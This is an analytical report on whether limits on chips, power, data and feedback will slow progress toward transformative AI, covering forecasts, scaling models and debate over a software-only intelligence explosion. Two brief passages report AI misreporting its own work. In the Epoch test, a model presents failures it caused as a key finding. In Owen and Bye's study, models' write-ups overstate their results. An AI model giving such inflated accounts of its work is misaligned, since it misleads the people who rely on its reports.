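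New supply can also ease shortages. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chips in 2023 and 2024. TSMC responded with plans to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 35,000 within a year, and memory makers switched production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind. Power then became the main worry, followed by space in the factories that make the most advanced chips. In 2024, Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometer chips, an advanced generation. AI chips now take about half of its most advanced capacity. Epoch AI had thought Nvidia might eventually outbid Apple for that space but left the possibility out of its main forecast. Emberson found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year on average while the bottleneck moved.

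This works only while investors keep paying. Edelman's rough rule is that they will spend about ten times AI's current annual revenue. In 2026, spending on AI chips and data centers was on course for almost $1 trillion, about five times the revenue of the generative AI market, so by that rule investors still had room to spend more.

### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

One forum post, written before GPT-5 came out, gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips used for training would slow sharply after that model. The post assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts, already more than the largest data center known at the time. Another tenfold increase would require a site of up to 2.5 gigawatts. If such a site took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only about 1.8-fold a year.

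The post's arithmetic was correct, but it rested on wrong assumptions. Developers don't need to put all the chips for one training run in one place, as readers pointed out and the author soon acknowledged. Construction was faster than the post assumed, partly because companies brought their own generators. And GPT-5 was not the giant leap the author had in mind. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out months before GPT-5. The post did list distributed training and a smaller GPT-5 among its reasons for giving only a 33% chance.

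Broader forecasts have also tended to be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

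An older forecast based on compute also predicted too late a date. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report was the best-known attempt of the early 2020s to predict when human-level AI would arrive from the amount of compute it would need. It put the most likely arrival around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls no longer plausible.

This record is stronger evidence against pessimism about AI in general than against delays from physical limits, because most of the forecasts Todd scored concerned test results or revenue, and few concerned chips or power. The forecasts are also less independent than they look, since one unexpectedly fast stretch of progress could have made nearly all of them too pessimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment, and Todd's own revenue forecast for the end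 of 2026 may prove too high.

### At ten times the scale

Some of the methods that have worked so far will soon reach their limits. AI companies can double their share of TSMC's most advanced capacity only once more. Epoch AI found that even if TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips from 2024 on, the compute available for training would rise about tenfold, which is less than two years of growth at the old rate. After that, more chips require more factories, and TSMC's total capacity grew only about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023.

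The same problem arises with power. If AI's power needs keep doubling every year from 60 gigawatts, they will reach almost 1,000 gigawatts at the end of 2030, not far below the 1,200-gigawatt capacity of all US power plants in 2024. In its fastest decade of gas-plant construction, the United States added about 25 gigawatts a year. AI companies' success in finding the first 60 gigawatts is therefore weak evidence that they can find another 900.

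Even people who expect very advanced AI soon don't assume that compute will keep growing as fast as it has. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* predicts that growth in training compute will slow, and it pushes back its dates for superintelligence slightly as a result.

Both Epoch AI studies stop at 2030. *AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for that year's largest training run would cost about $200 billion. If compute then kept growing fourfold a year while performance per dollar improved 49% a year, the hardware would cost more than $10 trillion in 2034.

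Sevilla and Edelman expect that after 2030, either construction will become so slow that AI progress slows too, or AI will automate enough work to speed up the economy and pay for its own expansion. Edelman's best guess for AI that can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person is 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to somewhere between 2045 and 2050.

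## Whether AI capabilities slow down when compute growth does

Slower growth in compute delays transformative AI only to the extent that AI's abilities depend on compute, and they also depend on methods. Supporters of a third view expect AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, and think the methods those systems find could bring transformative AI even if the supply of chips, power and data all stopped growing.

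Researchers measure progress in methods as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of its growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, with several near threefold. Efficiency multiplies the effect of compute, so tripling efficiency and using five times as much compute has about the same effect as using 15 times as much compute.

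Suppose growth in compute falls from fivefold to 1.55-fold a year, as in some of the forecasts for the 2030s. The length of the delay then depends mostly on what happens to methods:

| Progress in methods | Yearly growth in efficiency | Time to make five years' progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.35-fold | 18 years |
| Continues as before | 3-fold | 9 years |
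| Becomes twice as fast because AI does the research | 9-fold | 5 years |

### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if developers can improve their methods only by running experiments on chips. They start with an equation for the time horizon at 50% reliability:

time horizon = F(A × C)

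C is the compute that goes into training the model, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is some function that turns their product into a time horizon. A second equation, which economists use for the growth of ideas, describes how fast methods improve:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as β is above zero, each percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last. If E stayed flat, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, and at recent speeds it settles within months.

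Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take up constant shares of a developer's research compute. The two equations then combine into one:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. Under the model, both trends can be steady only if γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and the doubling time goes from seven months to 14. (These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold yearly growth is twofold growth, because two years of doubling make a fourfold increase.)

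The second equation leaves out both human and AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI researchers keep improving methods on the same hardware, so their result can't count as evidence against one. In an appendix, they add human researchers, giving them about two thirds of the weight in producing new methods, and find that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, but AI researchers could multiply much faster.

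### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They used two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores, and also measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

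If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups of models they compared. This rose to 95% once they corrected for Meta training all sizes of Llama on the same text, even though bigger models would have made better use of more text. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

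The data cover about four tenfold increases in compute, but only two families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The test also concerns only the first equation, so it shows how much a bigger training run helps when methods stay the same, but not whether improvements in methods come from experiments, people or AI.

### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. In those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. With these projections, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

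Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks only two years late. But if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay grows to seven years, because each further gain needs more compute than the last.

AI has since progressed faster than even the no-slowdown version of this forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, and the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so they need another 2.6 doublings to reach a month. That would take about nine months at the current pace, or until spring 2028 if each doubling took seven months, as it used to. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would hardly affect this milestone.

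In April 2026, models could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, almost six doublings short of month-long tasks. If this 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month around the start of 2028. At the old pace, it would not reach a month until the autumn of 2029, so a slowdown in 2028 could still cause a long delay.

### Faster progress without matching growth in compute

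The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, according to Kinniment and colleagues. At the old pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, rather than 27. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship still held, some developer's compute should also be growing about tenfold a year.

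| Measure of compute | Yearly growth | Time-horizon doubling it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| World capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| OpenAI's compute in 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| World capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic's compute, rough upper estimate | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
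| Growth needed to match METR's result | about 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The world figures come from Emberson and Li. The estimate for Anthropic multiplies its fourfold yearly growth in spending (You) by the 49% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. It is probably too high because chip rental prices rose in early 2026. It also includes chips that serve customers.

Growth in compute could therefore explain some of the faster progress at the leading developers, but not all of it. The fixed proportion in the model has not held. This gives some support to the view that there will be little delay, but it doesn't show what would happen in a real slowdown in compute growth, because the leading developers' compute grew several-fold a year throughout.

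### What else could explain the speed-up

Some of the speedup comes from changes in how METR measures. In January, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and added longer ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. METR changed its tasks again in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and says METR estimated how long they take. But even before the November change, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 4.3 months (131 days), much shorter than seven months.

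The speed-up also shows in other measures. Epoch AI compared four and found that three began improving two to three times as fast around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they learn to do so mainly through reinforcement learning. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50% gives it 50 times as much without adding any chips. Developers can make this shift only once, and they have largely made it already. If it were the whole explanation, progress should be slowing by now, but it isn't yet. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, was above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

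Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, and most of METR's tasks are like this. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon that grows tenfold a year may therefore overstate how fast AI is improving at work in general.

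In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that an earlier jump in results came from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers couldn't sustain. Todd also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Later evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that this judgment about productivity was too cautious.

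### How much AI contributes to AI research

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, for which METR had access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace by at least half. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

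Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for judging what a compute shortage would do. Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

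OpenAI's AI agents do well at some research tasks and badly at others. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind OpenAI's measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the work of checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding for inference.

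Finding a new method is harder than carrying out someone else's plan. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. In the human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of that method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. The test covered only one method, and a developer can spend far more on a promising idea, but the result suggests that AI has so far contributed more by speeding up people's projects than by coming up with the ideas.

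AI agents that do research also need chips. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of its researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen. A chip that is running an agent can't also run an experiment, so a shortage of chips would limit AI labor as well as experiments.

### The debate over a software-only intelligence explosion

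In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI finds better methods for building AI, and progress keeps accelerating without any more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI does more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. New ideas also become harder to find, so an explosion requires each round of improvement to increase research effort enough to make the next round come faster.

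Human researchers alone don't produce such a loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past progress in software, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, found that ideas become harder to find too quickly. They therefore asked how much AI would have to add. In their model, progress accelerates on its own, with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, if

R × S × K > 1

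R is the return to research, estimated at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. K is the gain in capability from better methods. The ECI rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold, so K is 6.5. S is the gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate S roughly, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. Passing it would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

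Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the figure is an average over a period when AI went from hardly helping to helping a great deal, so the latest models may add more per point. The calculation makes an explosion in 2026 look unlikely, but it provides little evidence about 2028.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

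The main objection to a software-only explosion, which Erdil raised, is that automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas. The objection is less serious the better they can substitute more thinking for more experiments.

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues give labor a weight of about two thirds and compute about one third. With those weights, ten times as much labor produces 4.7 times as much research effort on the same hardware. If every new idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, ten times as much labor would add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labor and compute to find out which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest experiments in which a company would give some teams more labor and others more compute, though these would be expensive.

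Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest form of the objection. If compute were already the limit, extra AI labor could not have sped up Anthropic's research about twofold while compute growth stayed the same. You's figures show that compute growth has not accelerated across the industry, but this is less certain for Anthropic, whose compute has probably grown faster than the industry's. Davidson also accepts that compute could become the limit later, when AI labor is much more abundant, and thinks an explosion "could go either way". Even without one, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

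Some methods also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If much of past progress was of this kind, some of the gains credited to better methods were due to bigger runs, and progress would slow if runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods stop helping until developers have more compute.

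One reply is that developers may have looked for methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for other kinds of methods. Davidson also argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured progress should depend on their growth. This is a guess about how companies keep their records, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

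An acceleration could also be confined to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms run faster, from the broad abilities that the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could keep improving at AI research, programming and mathematics on a fixed stock of chips while improving slowly at work where results are hard to check or take months to appear. Transformative AI also requires the broad abilities. They might follow quickly if automated researchers found, for example, a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples while doing it. Otherwise, developers would still need more compute, and more data from the kinds of work that AI does badly.

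## Whether AI is running out of training data

Within a year or two, developers will probably have trained models on nearly all the good text that people have published. They have several ways to keep improving models without more text. The most successful is reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a program can score. Much of the work that transformative AI would have to do can't be scored this way. A shortage of feedback on such work could delay transformative AI more than a shortage of text.

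### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of training data. It starts from the size of Google's index, which is about 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. A token is about four bytes, so the pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

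Villalobos and colleagues reduced their estimate of the supply of text because filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. They then multiplied it by three to five because developers can train on the same text several times. Epoch AI puts the result at about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The supply grows by at most 10% each year, while the largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold each year. At those rates, developers would use the whole supply in about 2028, with an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032.

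At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters:

6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 50 times the compute used for Grok 4. Villalobos and colleagues give a somewhat higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸, because they project a supply of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028. The amount of compute that can be used for training rises with the square of the amount of text.

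The limit comes much sooner if developers use more tokens per parameter. Many do so to make models cheaper to run, a practice called overtraining. Many recent models are also sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Measurements from early 2025 suggest that a model using 1/32 of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter best for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so a model that sparse might need 240 per active parameter.

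| Training method | Tokens per active parameter | Run that would use 300 trillion tokens, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of training compute | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Overtrained fivefold | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Sparse, 1/32 of parameters active | 240 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Overtrained a hundredfold | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4's run was already larger than the last of these, but developers overtrain only their small models that heavily.

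The forecast has been wrong before. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because they counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm.

Since the revision, datasets have grown about as fast as predicted. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. At that pace, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. But the 300 trillion figure counts each good text three to five times, so the distinct supply is only 60 to 100 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout's dataset is already about half that size. Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030* that developers could plausibly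 exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027.

The leading American developers don't publish the size of their datasets, but it can be roughly estimated from their training compute. Anthropic used at most 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models. A run of that size needs 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 63 trillion at 240. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next larger model, needs 71 trillion to 245 trillion tokens at the same ratios. The true figures are lower because part of the compute goes to reinforcement learning. So a shortage of text probably hasn't held back the leading models much so far, but it could hold back the next generation.

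### Repeating the same text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens understates the uncertainty about how far repetition can stretch the supply. Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes them as showing that training on the same text up to about four times is almost as good as having new text. Further repetition helps up to about 16 times and adds nothing after 40.

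In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, models that were too large or saw the text too often began to memorize it, and their error on new text rose. Larger models kept improving when the researchers strengthened weight decay, a setting that discourages memorization by keeping parameters small, to up to 30 times its usual level. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimated that with both changes, a developer could match the best result of the usual method with about a fifth of the text. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit from averaging, so the method need not make models expensive to run.

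A fivefold saving would cover about two years of growth in demand. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving would persist with more text, but 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as much as they used in their main experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that strong weight decay greatly reduces the harm from repetition. They recommend repeating text only up to a point, then spending further compute on a larger model. But Epoch AI calculated that if text stayed fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model could bring no more gain than a hundredfold increase in compute would with enough text. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is less than three years of progress.

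The most discouraging result comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They added one term to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

error = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η × D′)^β

D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or rewritten tokens, and η is the value of a repeated or rewritten token relative to a new one. As models grew from 14 million to 600 million parameters, η fell. Qin and colleagues calculate that using text four times is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models should repeat text less.

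For a model with 15 trillion parameters, their formula implies that repeating text endlessly would add only about 6% to the supply. Such a model is 25,000 times larger than any they tested, so the figure can't be taken literally. But if repetition does stop helping at that size, the supply shrinks to its 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens, and the largest possible training run at 20 tokens per parameter falls to between 1 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could reach that scale in their next round of models.

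### Text written by AI

AI can easily write enough text to fill the gap. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is not far from the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages. But it is unclear whether a model can learn anything from text that another model wrote.

Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that training on AI-written text could harm models. When they trained each model on the output of the one before, the text became more uniform and less realistic with every generation, an effect known as model collapse. Rare facts and unusual ways of writing disappear first, since a model seldom produces them. Other researchers replied that no developer trains models this way. In practice, developers add AI-written text to a large stock of human writing rather than replacing it, and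 Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing the two reduced the damage. Model collapse is therefore a reason to keep the human text and to filter AI text out of new web pages, but it doesn't rule out synthetic data.

Results since then are good but limited. Qin and colleagues cite a controlled study from 2025 in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased web text made training five to ten times faster. Their own experiments suggest that the advantage is largest for small models. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document in up to 16 ways, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. They extrapolate that training on these rewrites would not help models with 7 billion parameters or more. A stronger model might add explanations that the original lacked, so their result may apply more to paraphrasing by small models than to synthetic data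 in general. But rewriting a document can't add facts that neither the document nor the rewriting model contains.

Checking synthetic data can add new information. If a model writes a hundred solutions to a problem and a program removes the wrong ones, the remaining solutions are better than the model's usual work. Synthetic data has done best in mathematics, programming and games because programs can check the results in those fields.

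### Private text, paid text and video

AI developers have also looked for human text outside the public web. Fortune (2024) described deals with Reddit and news organizations, and expected pressure to use emails and text messages next. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, enough to delay the shortage by about a year and a half if developers could use all of it. They doubted that this would happen, because training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy, much of the text is low quality, and it belongs to competing companies.

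Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues dismissed this as uneconomical. The AI industry now spends more than that each year on chips and data centers, but it would do better to pay only for the kinds of text in shortest supply. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine among the scarce kinds.

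The law limits access to existing text. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) reports that an adviser to the European Union's top court concluded in autumn 2026 that training on news articles is lawful, though developers might owe publishers for using their work in live answers. A judge in Brazil ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian news. Many websites also block the programs that collect text for AI companies. These rules vary by country and site, so they are more likely to make text expensive than to stop training.

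Adding images and the world's public video to the text on the indexed web would make the raw supply of training data about four times as large, which would cover less than two years of growth in demand. Villalobos and colleagues estimated public video at 1,350 trillion tokens, or 1.4 million years of footage at about 30 tokens per second, and images at another 300 trillion. It is also unclear whether a token of video teaches a language model as much as a token of text, since the possible next frames of a video can't all be listed and given probabilities, as possible next words can. *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, and cites video and other media, along with synthetic data for reasoning, as the main reasons developers are unlikely to run out of data by 2030.

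### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning needs very little new text, because the model learns from its own attempts, but it does need a supply of problems whose solutions can be checked reliably.

In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning taught models anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models several attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the problems. Reinforcement learning seemed to make models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, while narrowing the range of approaches they tried. In another experiment, s1, about 1,000 worked solutions were enough to bring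 an ordinary model close to those trained with reinforcement learning. That few examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. If that were true in general, reinforcement learning could never take models far beyond what they learned in pretraining, and a shortage of text would eventually hold back both.

These experiments used little reinforcement learning by today's standards, at most a few hundred training steps. Even if their conclusions are correct, developers could still make progress in cycles. They could train a model to solve problems on its first attempt that used to take it a hundred attempts, then pretrain the next model on those solutions. The next model should then be able to solve harder problems within a hundred attempts.

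AI has since solved problems that no person had, so it can't have copied those solutions from its training data. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and help with other long-open mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

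Even if the original models would have found the proofs with enough attempts, this makes little practical difference for long tasks. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 1.4 billion, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about one in seven. Making a model more reliable at small steps it already knows can let it do things that were out of reach before.

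The proofs rule out the most pessimistic view, that models can only repeat what people have already worked out. They don't show that reinforcement learning could keep making models better if pretraining stopped improving, because OpenAI credits both methods for Astra's abilities and outsiders can't separate their contributions.

### Work that no program can check

Mathematical proofs are unusually good material for reinforcement learning because a computer can check every step with very little computation. Few jobs produce work that can be checked so easily. A research plan or a chart, for example, can be wrong in ways that only an experienced person notices.

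In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standard for human employees, where 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

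The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable produced a cluttered one, even though it had many examples to follow. But Fable could already make basic charts, so Epoch AI had removed that task.

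In November, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and again none met the standard. The two leaders tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the test and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. So models that do equally well on benchmarks can differ widely on work that is hard to check. Fable 5.2's score also suggests that a developer can improve quickly at such work. This is a small test at one research organization, and graders who know what good work looks like may still disagree about the details.

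*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports an even lower score, 12%, for the best model tested on difficult tasks from fields such as biology, chip design and law. But the benchmark also includes software and cybersecurity, where programs can check much of the work, so the low score may mostly reflect how hard the tasks are.

Developers can create feedback for this kind of work by paying experts to grade it. If grading one attempt takes two hours at $100 an hour, a million graded attempts cost $200 million, which is small next to what the leading developers spend on compute. AI graders would be far cheaper, but Hong found that the models rated their own output above better human work, and training on such judgments would reinforce the models' faults. So for office work that an expert can judge by examining it, a lack of automatic checks is more likely to raise costs than to delay AI by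 many years.

### Feedback that takes months

Money helps less when results take a long time to appear. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. That is a good result, but someone had to make and test each protein to get it. Similarly, *AI in 2030* predicts that drug development will remain slow because clinical trials still take years, even though AI can propose more candidate drugs.

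Suppose AI needs 20 rounds of trial and correction to become good at some kind of work. That takes about three weeks if each round lasts a day, but five years if each lasts three months, however many chips the developer owns. Running a thousand experiments at once gives the model more to learn from in each round but doesn't make the round shorter. Accurate simulations would help, and developers already have them for some physical systems. But building one for a living cell or a company's customers requires much of the knowledge that the AI is supposed to find.

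Robotics has a similar problem. People have put a lot of text on the web but have recorded few of the forces and movements involved in physical work, and a robot can't practice in the real world faster than real time. A large fleet can practice in parallel, but someone has to build and repair it. In management, a decision may take a year to show results, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs, as a test of such messy work, but a single café provides only one business's worth of experience a year.

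How much slow feedback delays transformative AI depends on the milestone. It should have little effect on when AI automates AI research, which consists largely of code and experiments that finish in hours or days. For the world economy to grow several times faster, there must also be progress in factories, laboratories and construction, where the delay could last years. That delay would be much shorter if better training methods let AI learn as much from each trial as people do.

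## How fast advanced chips can be made, and how much AI they can run

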